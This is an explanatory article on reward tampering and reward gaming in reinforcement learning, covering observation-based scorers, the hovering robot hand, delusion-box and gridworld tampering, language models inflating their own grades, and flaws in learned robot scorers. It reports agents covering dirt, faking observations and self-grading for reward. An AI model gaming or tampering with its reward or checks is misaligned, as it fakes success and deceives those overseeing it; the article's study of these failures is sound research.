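# Reward tampering and the exploitation of learned reward models that score an agent's observations

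## Rewards computed from observations and how they come apart from the goal

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent, which may be a robot arm, a game-playing program or a language model that operates a web browser, takes actions and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. For most tasks outside games, somebody has to build the program that computes the reward. That program works from camera images, a video, a screenshot or the agent's own report of what it did, because it has no direct access to what happened in the world. Textbooks, by contrast, usually treat the reward as something the environment supplies, correct by definition.

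A reward computed from observations can be high even when the agent hasn't done the task. The agent can interfere with the process that produces its reward, for instance by changing what the camera shows or altering the program that computes the reward. Researchers call this reward tampering. The agent can also leave that process alone and reach situations that the program wrongly scores as success.

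### States, observations and two reward functions

At each time step the world is in a state s, which includes everything that could matter to the task, such as where each object lies, how firmly the gripper holds it, and whether there is still dirt behind the sofa. The agent usually does not receive the state. Instead it receives an observation o, such as a camera frame, and chooses an action. The world then moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and is now usually a neural network. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from the history of past actions and observations to a probability distribution over the next action. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over many steps.

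"Reward" can refer to two functions. The intended reward, R\*(s), is the number the designer would give with full knowledge of the state s. The implemented reward, R(o), is the number the agent receives, computed from an observation o by a program or model called the scorer. The observation is o = O(s), where O is the process, including cameras, that turns a state into an observation. Training therefore maximizes R(O(s)), which the designer hopes will track R\*(s).

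If two states s₁ and s₂ produce the same observation, then R(O(s₁)) = R(O(s₂)), however much R\*(s₁) and R\*(s₂) differ. A better scorer does not help, because the observation lacks the information needed to tell the states apart. More observations might help, such as those from a second camera or frames from a moment earlier. If the two states produce different observations, the scorer can still get one of them wrong, but a better scorer could in principle fix that error.

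*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early catalogue of such failures, pointed out that most reinforcement learning research assumes the agent experiences its reward directly, even when it only partly observes everything else. Its example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and could therefore earn the reward by closing its eyes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an actual experiment in which people judged simulated robots from short videos. The standard versions of these tasks subtract reward for large joint torques, but the team removed that penalty because people can't see torques in a video.

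In a simulator the gap can be closed, because the physics engine reports the exact position of every object and a one-line test on those positions can decide whether the bowl is on the plate. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, notes that such tests are confined to simulation because perception on real hardware only estimates the position. Researchers can also measure how far R(o) has drifted from R\*(s) most easily in a simulator. This requires a held-out measurement, which is a check of the outcome that isn't used to compute the reward.

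### Kinds of scorer

The oldest kind of reward computed from observations is a hand-written rule over sensor values. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives one for making a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. It multiplies a backward-roll term by (1 + 0.3 × height + two smaller terms), and it took two hours to write. Rules like this fail when the writer leaves something out. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The rule rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

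A success classifier is a model trained on labelled successes and failures to judge whether new attempts succeeded. The ones in *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot policies trained against learned rewards, are small and specific to one task each. Two cameras yield 128 visual features per observation. The classifier takes the average of the last five recorded feature vectors, together with the difference between that average and the first vector of the episode. One such classifier was trained on 384 attempts, of which 91 were successes. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 scorers for robots, that this kind of classifier can reject only the sorts of failed ending that its negative examples cover.

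Image-text similarity can serve as a reward without any training on the task. Models such as CLIP turn images and sentences into vectors, placing an image close to its caption. The reward is the similarity between the current camera frame and a sentence describing the goal. It measures how closely the frame resembles the description, which is related to success but not the same as it. A variant called RoboCLIP compares the robot's video with a single demonstration and gives a reward only once, at the end of the episode.

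A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text, so a designer can ask it questions about what they show. Some VLM judges answer yes or no to whether a video shows the robot accomplishing the task, while others score the video against a rubric. RoboReward gives a grade from 1 to 5 at the end of an episode, and ReWorld, which judges computer-generated robot videos, scores task completion separately from physical realism, visual quality and the plausibility of the robot's body.

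Finally, some models predict progress from video, typically as a number between 0 and 1 for each frame. This gives the learning algorithm feedback long before the task is finished. One method, GVL, shuffles the frames and asks a VLM for the percentage of completion in each, so that the VLM cannot infer progress from their order. Another, TOPReward, uses the probability that a VLM assigns to an affirmative answer about whether the task is complete. Many progress models learn from demonstrations, with elapsed time as the label. Liang and colleagues stress that this assumes later frames show more progress. The assumption holds in a successful demonstration but fails when a robot stalls or drops what it was carrying.

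A learned reward model is a scorer learned from data rather than written as a rule by a programmer. The data can be human comparisons, as in the best-known case of a misled scorer.

### The robot hand

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognize the desired behavior but cannot easily write it down as a formula. Their method runs three processes at once. The policy acts and produces video. A person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the reward predictor r̂(o, a), learns to match those choices by assigning rewards to observations and actions. The policy trains on these predicted rewards because asking a person about every step would take far too much time.

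The link between the numbers and the choices is a standard formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. For clips 1 and 2, with the sums running over the steps of each clip,

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(Σ r̂₁) / (exp(Σ r̂₁) + exp(Σ r̂₂)).

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. If clip 1's total is one point higher, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person picks it; if the totals are equal, it gives 50%. Training adjusts r̂ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The working version also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. The method needs little human effort. Teaching a backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

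In its announcement of this work, OpenAI reported that a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover in front of it instead, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The people comparing the clips mistook this for a real grasp.

OpenAI did not publish a step-by-step account, but the method suggests how this happened. Early in training, the hand moves more or less at random, and in some clips it happens to overlap the object on the screen. When a person compares one of these clips with one where the hand is nowhere near the object, they pick the overlap. The predictor learns to score such images highly. The policy update then makes the movements that produced them more likely, so more of the next clips show overlap. Real grasps are harder to produce and offer little extra reward because they look much the same. None of these steps requires the policy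 to represent the camera or the evaluator.

Three links connect the goal to what the agent learns, and the case shows what each of them does.

- *World to observation.* A single camera flattens depth. A hand around a ball and a hand hovering in front of the ball are very different states that give nearly the same picture, so the distinction that mattered most was missing from the video.
- *Observation to score.* A careful judge of such a picture would answer that it does not settle the matter. The method allowed for this: a person could mark two clips as impossible to compare, and the comparison then stayed out of the data. But that option helps only people who notice that they cannot tell. Instead the evaluators made a false positive, a failure counted as a success, and the predictor learned it from them. Machine scorers have not got past this difficulty. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators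 in 2026 and found none that signals when the decisive view is missing.
- *Score to learning update.* The algorithm worked as designed here. It raised the probability of whatever had scored well, and so passed the error on to the policy. This link can also fail by itself. Leike and colleagues mention the machine register that holds the reward signal as one thing an agent might interfere with, and they add that even a correct reward can produce bad behaviour if the agent explores too little or training stalls.

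OpenAI addressed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easy for the evaluators to estimate. The evaluators and the learning algorithm stayed the same, but the lines changed O so that the two states that had looked alike now looked different.

### Hacking, gaming and tampering

Leike and colleagues use "reward hacking" for any case in which an agent gets more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. They divide these cases according to what happens to that process.

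In reward gaming, the process that computes the reward stays intact and the agent exploits an error in it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the usual example, a boat in the video game CoastRunners. The scoring code worked as written, but it awarded points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress around it. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

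In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. Leike and colleagues list four possible targets, which are the feedback that trains the reward model, the observation the model receives, the code that runs it, and the register that stores the reward. Their example is a bug in Super Mario World that lets a player execute arbitrary code from inside the game, and so in theory set a higher score. A more accurate scorer should, in principle, prevent gaming. It may do nothing against tampering, which bypasses or changes the scorer, so defending against tampering requires protecting the integrity of the software, hardware and feedback.

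*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides tampering into two kinds. Reward-function tampering changes the scorer or the feedback that trains it. Input tampering leaves the scorer unchanged but changes the relation between the world and what the scorer receives. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. The extreme version is the "delusion box", an imagined device that gives an agent full control over its own inputs. Ordinary actions also change this relation, as when a robot turns its head and changes what its camera shows about the room, so Everitt and colleagues count only changes "beyond its intended range of variation".

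Researchers draw the lines between these terms differently. Everitt and colleagues first say that tampering excludes gaming, but later call input tampering a kind of gaming in which a doctored input fools the scorer. Krakovna and colleagues, who include several of the same people, treat tampering as a kind of specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving its intended outcome. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses "reward hacking" only for exploiting a misspecified reward, which is close to what Leike and colleagues mean by gaming alone. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, specification gaming and reward tampering as synonymous or closely related names.

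*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a formal definition based only on how two reward functions rank behaviours. In its example, a cleaning robot's true reward is 1 for cleaning only the attic and 2 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. The proxy reward is 1 for the attic and 0 for the bedroom and kitchen. The proxy is hackable because it ranks these options in the opposite order. Since the definition ignores mechanism, it covers both gaming and tampering but does not distinguish between them.

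The term "wireheading" is used even more loosely. It recalls experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a button to stimulate an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre, neglecting food and sleep. Some authors use it narrowly, for an agent that alters its reward program or that program's output. Others use it for almost the whole family of problems. A claim that a system does or does not wirehead is therefore unclear unless its author defines the term.

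The robot hand falls between these definitions. There is a good case for calling it gaming, because the hand moved only where it was free to move, the camera kept working, and no code changed. Krakovna and colleagues classify it as specification gaming and attribute it to inaccurate human feedback.

But the hand example could also be called input tampering. Everitt and colleagues judge tampering by what the scorer's input reveals about the features that matter to the task, not by whether the camera still works. They point out that an agent that puts a picture in front of the lens leaves the camera's workings alone, yet most people would still call this tampering. Their test is roughly whether the input would change if the relevant feature did. A grasp and a miss give clearly different images when the hand is beside the ball, but almost the same image when it is in front of the ball, so by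 moving there the hand removed most of the connection between grasping and the image. Wang and colleagues likewise put "camera-angle hacks" in the same class as reward tampering and the rewriting of software tests.

Reward-function tampering seems the weakest of the three readings. The argument for it is that the evaluators' choices were training data, and the hand's position led to false choices in that data. But the evaluators answered honestly through the normal channel, and if that counts as interference with feedback, so does every clip that a person happens to misjudge.

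Whether the behavior counts as gaming or input tampering depends on the "intended range of variation", which nobody had specified. A hand that reaches for a ball will sometimes pass in front of it, so the designers must have meant to allow some occlusion, but they had no reason to say how much. Gaming seems the better label because the hand used only the kind of movement the task called for, whereas a robot that knocked the camera aside would be a much clearer case of tampering.

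## How an agent can alter the scorer or what the scorer sees

A robot that knocks its camera aside has only crude control over what the scorer sees. In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out what an agent with complete control would do. Their delusion box sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At every step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a small program d for the box to run. The world responds to the action with an observation oᵉ, and the box turns this into

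o = d(oᵉ),

which is all the agent receives. At the start d passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it at any time.

Whether an agent uses the box to rewrite its observations depends on what it maximizes. Ring and Orseau compared four idealized agents with unlimited computing power. A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it has the box set the reward to its maximum of 1 and leave everything else alone. A goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations fit a certain description, so it has the box produce the shortest sequence that fits. A prediction-seeking agent succeeds by guessing its next observation, so it has the box produce something easy to guess. These last two agents no longer receive real observations. Only an agent that maximizes knowledge avoids constant use of the box, since it learns nothing about the world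 from observations it wrote itself.

The reinforcement learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to having one, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least p per step. Leaving it alone gives at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), which assumes that honest behaviour earns a perfect reward of 1 whenever there is no box. Using the box therefore has the higher expected reward once p > 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 77% for r̄ = 0.7. The agent may well start using it at a lower probability, because these bounds favour leaving the box alone.

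Once the box gives a reward of 1 at every step, the agent can lose reward only if something damages its code. Ring and Orseau argue, for a simplified case, that the best reinforcement learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. They present most of these results as "statements" with supporting arguments, not as theorems.

### Finding the paths from action to reward

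A real robot can control much less of what it observes than an agent with a delusion box can, so it matters which parts of the reward process it can reach. Everitt and colleagues analyse this with causal influence diagrams, which have a square for each decision, a diamond for each reward and a circle for everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward from clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, and a longer path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks. The designers want people to click because a post suits their interests, but the path through opinions gives the system an incentive to change what people think if that makes them click more.

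An agent can have a reason to influence some variable X for the sake of reward only if X lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward. Without such a path, either the agent can't affect X or X can't affect the reward. (There is one further reason to influence something, which is to learn more from it, but that also works through the agent's later decisions.)

The rule can rule out a reason to tamper but can't show that one exists in a particular system, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. For diagrams with a single decision, *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that if the path exists, then at least one system with that diagram gives the agent a reason to control X. The proof builds a system in which every variable on the path copies the one before it and all the others stay at 0, so the reward equals the decision, which is 0 or 1. The agent chooses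 1. If the decision stayed at 1 but X took the value that a decision of 0 would have given it, the reward would fall to 0, so the agent's choice earns reward only because of its effect on X.

### Rocks and diamonds: changing the scorer

Everitt and colleagues apply the method to a gridworld, a toy environment in which an agent moves between the squares of a grid. This one contains rocks and diamonds that the agent can push. The task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. In the first version the agent can change the reward function, which is

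R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in goal area).

The designer wants θ_diamond = +1 and θ_rock = −1. The program starts with these values reversed, so at first it rewards rocks. A user stands next to the agent's starting square, and if the agent walks over the user's square, both values become correct. Two other squares each hold one of the values, which flips between −1 and +1 whenever the agent steps on that square.

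A standard agent, which maximizes the total reward it receives, sets both values to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. Given the starting values, it needs to visit the θ_diamond square once and go around the user, who would otherwise correct the values. A rock and a diamond in the goal area then give a reward of 2 per step. With the correct values, the same pair would give 0, and the diamond alone would give 1.

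The general model behind this example is a decision process in which the reward at time t is R(sₜ; θₜ) and the intended reward is R\*(sₜ) = R(sₜ; θ\*). The next θ depends on the current θ, the state, the agent's action and the intended value θ\*, so the model covers both the user's corrections and the agent's interference. In the diagram, the path the designer wants the agent to use runs from the action through the state of the world to the reward. A second path runs from the action through θ to the reward, bypassing the rocks and diamonds.

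Nothing in the grid marks the second path as illegitimate. Everitt and colleagues accept that the squares holding the values are like any others, and that an ordinary decision process does not define tampering. Someone therefore has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and which conditions the designer was relying on. Here, the designer was relying on the agent not to walk around the user or step on the two value squares.

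### Rocks and diamonds: changing the view

In the second version, the reward function is fixed but the agent can change the observation. The agent and the scorer share a view of four squares, above and to the right of the agent. The scorer counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Two special squares add fake objects to the view, one adding diamonds and the other rocks. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to small pictures that the agent tapes over parts of its camera lens. The fakes move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth removes them all.

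The most rewarding plan is to visit the diamond-faking square until all four squares in view show a diamond, and then look at the goal area. The real task takes only two steps, one up and one to the right, to put the diamond where it belongs. Tampering takes longer to set up but yields more reward per step afterwards, so a standard agent would presumably do the real task instead if the episode were short enough.

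Formally, the observation is oₜ = O(sₜ; φₜ), where φ describes how the features that matter to the task turn into an observation. Input tampering means pushing φ outside its intended range. The path to reward now has one more link:

action → φ (the observation function) → observation → reward.

An agent that chooses its actions from the same observations the scorer sees has some reason not to corrupt them, because a fake diamond may hide something it needs to know. This is a minor problem in the gridworld, where the agent only has to find the goal area again, but a robot that covered its only camera could do little else. If the scorer has its own camera, the agent no longer has this reason to hold back. A robot arm that steers by a camera on its wrist can block the scorer's fixed camera and still see what it is doing. Sharing observations also doesn't help if the agent can edit them selectively,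 as the reinforcement learning agent with the delusion box does when it overwrites the reward and keeps the rest.

These claims are about the best available plan, and agents trained by trial and error do find such plans, at least in small worlds. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a simulated room of 25 squares with four patches of dirt, a bin, and a simple sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. Osei trained a neural network for 500 episodes on the sensor's score, with extra guidance towards the dirt and the bin. The trained agent scored 23 out of a possible 24, having covered two patches and put nothing in the bin.

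Osei also wrote two fixed programs by hand, one that cleans honestly and one that only covers with the rug. Across 20 layouts, the sensor scored them almost equally, at 23.9 and 24.0. But an agent can learn to tamper simply because tampering is easier to find, since covering takes a single action and cleaning takes a long sequence that an agent exploring at random rarely completes.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran four models, without further training, on text versions of older safety gridworlds. In one, Tomato Watering, the reward counts tomatoes that look watered, and a bucket over the agent's head makes them all look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a true reward of 3.41, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both. Çağatan and Zhao call the gap "consistent with exploiting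 the observation channel", and a stronger claim would be hard to support. The prompts didn't state the goal, so the models may have reached the bucket by accident, and an agent that fully exploited it could have scored about 55.

### When tampering beats the task

A path in a diagram does not show whether tampering earns more reward than the task. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) gives conditions under which it always does. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Task actions must affect the observation only by changing the state of the world, and they must earn at most r per step on average, where r is less than 1. In any state, the agent must also be able to take a tampering action that affects the observation directly and earns an average of 1. Africa and Ting prove that, under these conditions, an agent maximizing its long-run reward prefers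 tampering to every task action in every state.

The proof is short. Suppose r = 0.7, and suppose the agent discounts the future by 0.9 per step, so that a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value, two steps away for 81%, and so on. Tampering forever is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10,

and no plan can beat this, because no step can pay more than 1. Now let the agent take one task action and do whatever is best from then on. It earns at most 0.7 immediately and 0.9 × 10 = 9 later, which makes 9.7. The difference of 0.3 is just 1 − r, whatever the discount. An agent that kept to the task forever would collect at most 7.

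So the result stands or falls with its assumptions, and each of them can fail in practice.

An agent can usually tamper only in certain places. In the gridworlds, it has to walk to a special square. If preparation takes k steps without reward, tampering is worth 10 × 0.9ᵏ, compared with 7 for steady work on the task. Tampering is therefore worthwhile after three steps of preparation (7.29) but not four (6.56). Agents that discount future reward less will accept longer detours, up to 35 steps with a discount factor of 0.99.

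Each use of tampering may also carry a penalty c. Tampering forever is then worth (1 − c)/(1 − 0.9), so an agent that can earn 0.7 at the task without tampering does better to do the task if c is above 0.3.

The assumption that tampering yields the maximum reward matters less, because in the long run any reward above r would be enough to favor tampering. But r depends on how good the agent is. If the scorer gives full marks for honest success, an agent that nearly always succeeds gains almost nothing by tampering, so the incentive is strongest on tasks the agent finds hard. Greater capability may also allow ways of tampering that a weaker agent couldn't carry out, so more capable agents aren't necessarily safer overall.

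The definition of a task action also has a problem. Read literally, it would count taping a picture over the lens as a task action, because the picture is part of the state of the world and the observation afterwards depends only on that state. The test for input tampering that Everitt and colleagues use doesn't have this problem.

The lemma describes the best policy, which training may not find, because an agent that never tries the tampering action never learns how much reward it gives.

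### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested their prediction in a setting where all its assumptions hold. A language model answers a prompt and then grades its own answer from 0 to 1, and this grade is the reward. The model can always give itself a 1 without penalty.

They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. One was to decide whether a film review is positive or negative, and another was single-digit arithmetic. The third was to summarize a news article in one sentence, which they scored by how many words the summary shares with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds over 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

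- *Control.* The model only answers, and an external score of the answer is the reward.
- *Honest.* The model answers and grades itself, but the reward is still the external score.
- *Selfgrade.* The model answers and grades itself, and its grade is the reward.

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward, not from the act of grading.

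In Africa and Ting's Selfgrade condition, where the agent's grade for its own work sets its reward, the reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. In Selfgrade, inflation was about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. When the reward ignored the grade, inflation was near zero or negative on film reviews and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear, but it was still about 0.55 on summaries.

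Cutting the link removed about 0.37 of the inflation on summaries, which is less than half. Africa and Ting attribute the rest to ordinary overconfidence, but some of it may come from measuring quality by word overlap with a reference summary. Good summaries can use different words from the reference, so their overlap is rarely close to 1, and a model that rates a decent summary 0.7 will look overconfident.

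The experiment shows that training strengthens tampering when only tampering is rewarded. It provides little evidence about how a model would choose between tampering and work, because in the Selfgrade condition a good answer earned nothing. This also makes one of the findings harder to interpret. Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks, but Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and tampering as two sources of reward that add up. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do the arithmetic and nothing in the training pushed it to stop.

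### A capped reward that the agent can refill

If agents tamper because tampering gives them the maximum reward forever, one defence is to limit the total reward it can give. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with a "satiation" reward modelled on hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and falls when the agent satisfies it. The agent's total drive D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and its reward at each step is the amount by which D has fallen.

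Over an episode, these rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, because everything in between cancels. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the agent cannot earn more than that, with or without discounting.

The agents earned the satiation reward in addition to a reward for the task. In the main task, DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps, and it earns a reward of nearly 1 for doing so quickly. Metoyer then gave some agents an action that resets all three needs to zero. This is input tampering, because it changes the need levels that the reward function reads.

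Agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, KeyCorridor, the count fell from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20.

The dominance lemma can't explain this, because its conditions don't hold. The first reset pays 0.75, but another one straight afterwards pays nothing, since there is no drive left to relieve. Abandoning the task isn't the best plan either. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task, and on every one the agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting once or twice and also solving the task. An agent that never solves it can't get past 0.75. When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents, they collected about 0.7. (This check came after the experiments, and it assumes that the agent can see the whole grid, which the trained agents couldn't.)

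The trained agents' choices among the seven available actions stayed close to random. When needs grew slowly, they pressed the reset button on 6% to 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected by chance. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one episode in six. Metoyer calls this "wireheading", which suggests something more purposeful, but also gives a more careful summary, that the learning algorithm fails to learn the task and the policy stays diffuse.

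Why it fails is less certain. Metoyer argues that an agent acting at random presses the button so often that it already collects most of the 0.75. Training then has little left to improve except the timing of the presses, and these frequent small rewards drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer didn't test this directly, but the training records fit it. All but one of the 80 DoorKey runs reached the goal at some point, typically very early. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task first, so most had no skill for the button to displace.

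The satiation reward was useful as long as the agent couldn't refill it. In one of the DoorKey settings, agents with the task reward alone solved 11 of 20 runs. Adding satiation raised this to 20, and adding satiation together with the reset action lowered it to 1. For that same setting Metoyer also tried charging for each reset:

| Charge per reset | Runs solved (of 20) | Median share of steps spent resetting |
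|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |
| no reset action | 20 | – |

A penalty of 0.1 for pressing the button was enough to make agents do the task again in every run, although they learned more slowly than agents without a reset action, and in 7 of the 20 runs they still pressed the button at least once per episode. Metoyer had predicted that most agents would keep pressing it at this penalty and that only about 3 runs would succeed. The threshold lies between 0.01 and 0.1, a range Metoyer did not test. These results come from one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings. The setting that controls how strongly training encourages random behaviour could matter a good deal, since the failed agents behaved almost at random.

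Penalizing tampering also helped in Osei's cleaning room. A penalty for covering dirt, or for still carrying it when time ran out, stopped the agent from using the rug, and it delivered two of the four patches to the bin. The improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because half of each training batch now consisted of demonstrations of honest cleaning. In both studies, the designer knew the exploit in advance and the simulator could count every use of it. A scorer that works from a camera image has no such count, and it can't penalize the agent for blocking the view if the blocked view fools it.

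## How learned scorers misread images, videos and screens

A learned scorer can give a wrong score even when the camera's view is clear and nobody has altered the scorer's code. For example, it may give a high score to a video that plainly shows the robot picking up the wrong cup. Its errors depend on how it computes a score from pixels and on what its training data left out, so scorers of the same type tend to make similar errors.

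### Similarity between a picture and a sentence

For image-text similarity, let e_l be CLIP's vector for a sentence such as "press the button" and e_o its vector for the current camera frame. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

r = (e_l · e_o) / (‖e_l‖ × ‖e_o‖).

Dividing by the vectors' lengths leaves only their directions, so the score lies between −1 and 1 and is highest when both vectors point the same way. Designers often multiply this score by a weight and add it to a reward that is 1 on success and 0 otherwise, so the agent gets some feedback before its first success.

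That feedback helps only if the score rises as the task advances. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (*MARVL*, 2026) plotted the score for a simulated robot arm that presses a button correctly from start to finish. The score wavered and often fell as the arm got closer to the goal.

The formula shows how this can happen. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the score changes by e_l · Δ when the frame's vector changes by Δ from one step to the next. Part of Δ comes from the button going down, and the rest comes from the arm's new posture, its shadow, and the gripper hiding the button. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, and captions rarely mention that a button is a centimetre lower than before, so the button's movement probably has little effect on the score. If that movement raises the score by 0.01 while hiding the button lowers it by 0.03, the score drops by 0.02 just as the robot succeeds.

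Zhou and colleagues also mapped the vectors for images of five tasks, each seen from three camera positions. The vectors grouped by camera position rather than by task. When they scored the images against all five instructions, the matching instruction's score barely stood out from the others.

Irrelevant behaviour can also earn a small positive score at every step, because any picture of a robot arm near a button somewhat matches the sentence describing the task. Suppose hovering earns 0.2 per step and the episode ends on success. An agent that hovers for 100 steps collects 20, while one that finishes in 10 steps collects about 2 plus any reward for success.

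Zhou and colleagues were looking for faults that their own method, MARVL, would repair. Their evidence about progress is a plot rather than a correlation over many runs. But the weakness follows from the formula, not their simulator, because a nearly finished task can resemble its description as well as a finished one does.

### Graders of robot videos

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained the VLM of the same name to assign grades from 1 to 5 by a fixed rubric. A 1 means the final state shows no change relevant to the goal. A 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, a 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means the robot has met every requirement. The team chose grades after simulation tests in which robots learned much less well from a learned scorer that output only yes or no.

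Failures to learn from were hard to find. Most robot videos in public collections are demonstrations that people recorded for robots to imitate, so nearly all of them deserve a 5, and a model trained on these alone could do well by always predicting 5. Lee and colleagues therefore created failures from successful videos by changing the instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot earns partial credit if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a 1 if it is to clean the pot. They also cut some videos off early without changing the instruction. A further set of robot trials, scored by people, supplied some real failures.

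The team fine-tuned two versions of the VLM Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on the resulting 45,072 examples. Training without the manufactured failures raised the smaller model's average error from 0.845 to 1.450 grades.

The benchmark measures the mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |predicted grade − true grade|,

on 2,831 videos whose grades people had checked. Of 22 models, the larger RoboReward had the lowest error at 0.665. GPT-5 mini followed at 0.691, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model specialized for robots, reached 0.906, and the weakest model 1.607. Performance was uneven, however, and on one set of videos of a two-armed robot the larger RoboReward was off by 1.394 grades on average.

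Mean absolute error (MAE) doesn't show whether a scorer is too generous or too strict. A scorer that grades five out of six videos correctly but gives the sixth, a complete failure, a 5 instead of a 1 has an MAE of 4/6, or 0.67. A scorer that is one grade too strict on two thirds of the videos has the same MAE. Only the first scorer rewards a complete failure as a perfect success, and that matters far more when training an agent. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, lower MAE went with better trained robots (a correlation of 0.83), so MAE is informative, but it doesn't count false positives.

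### Progress models and the clock

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a progress model of the same name, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. (This is a different group from the Liang and colleagues who surveyed robot scorers.) For each frame, the model assigns a probability to each of ten progress levels between 0 and 1, and the reward is the probability-weighted average of those levels. As in many other progress models, frames in a successful video are labeled by elapsed time, so frame t of T gets the label t/T.

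The team couldn't use elapsed time to label failed attempts, so it also trained the model to pick the better of two videos. Some pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task. Others contain a video of the right task and a video of a different one, or a normal video and a copy that runs partly backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. The training data contain over a million videos from 21 kinds of robot.

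For testing, the team recorded 976 new videos at three institutions. One measure is the correlation between score and elapsed time in successful videos. The other, Kendall's τ, looks at pairs of attempts at the same task that differ in quality:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

Robometer reached 0.94 on the correlation and 0.64 on τ, while the larger RoboReward reached 0.88 and 0.47. If no scores tie, a τ of 0.64 means that 82% of the pairs are in the right order.

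A scorer's output can correlate highly with time even when the scorer is poor at recognizing failure. When Robometer was trained on progress labels alone, its correlation was 0.93, but its τ was only 0.31, and it scored the ends of successful attempts just 0.08 higher than the ends of other attempts on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding comparisons without real failures raised this gap to 0.24, and including real failures raised it to 0.32. This is probably because the progress label, t/T, measures only how much of the run has elapsed. A model can predict it well by recognizing how late in a typical run a frame comes, and a failed attempt often contains the same reaching, grasping and lifting as a successful one.

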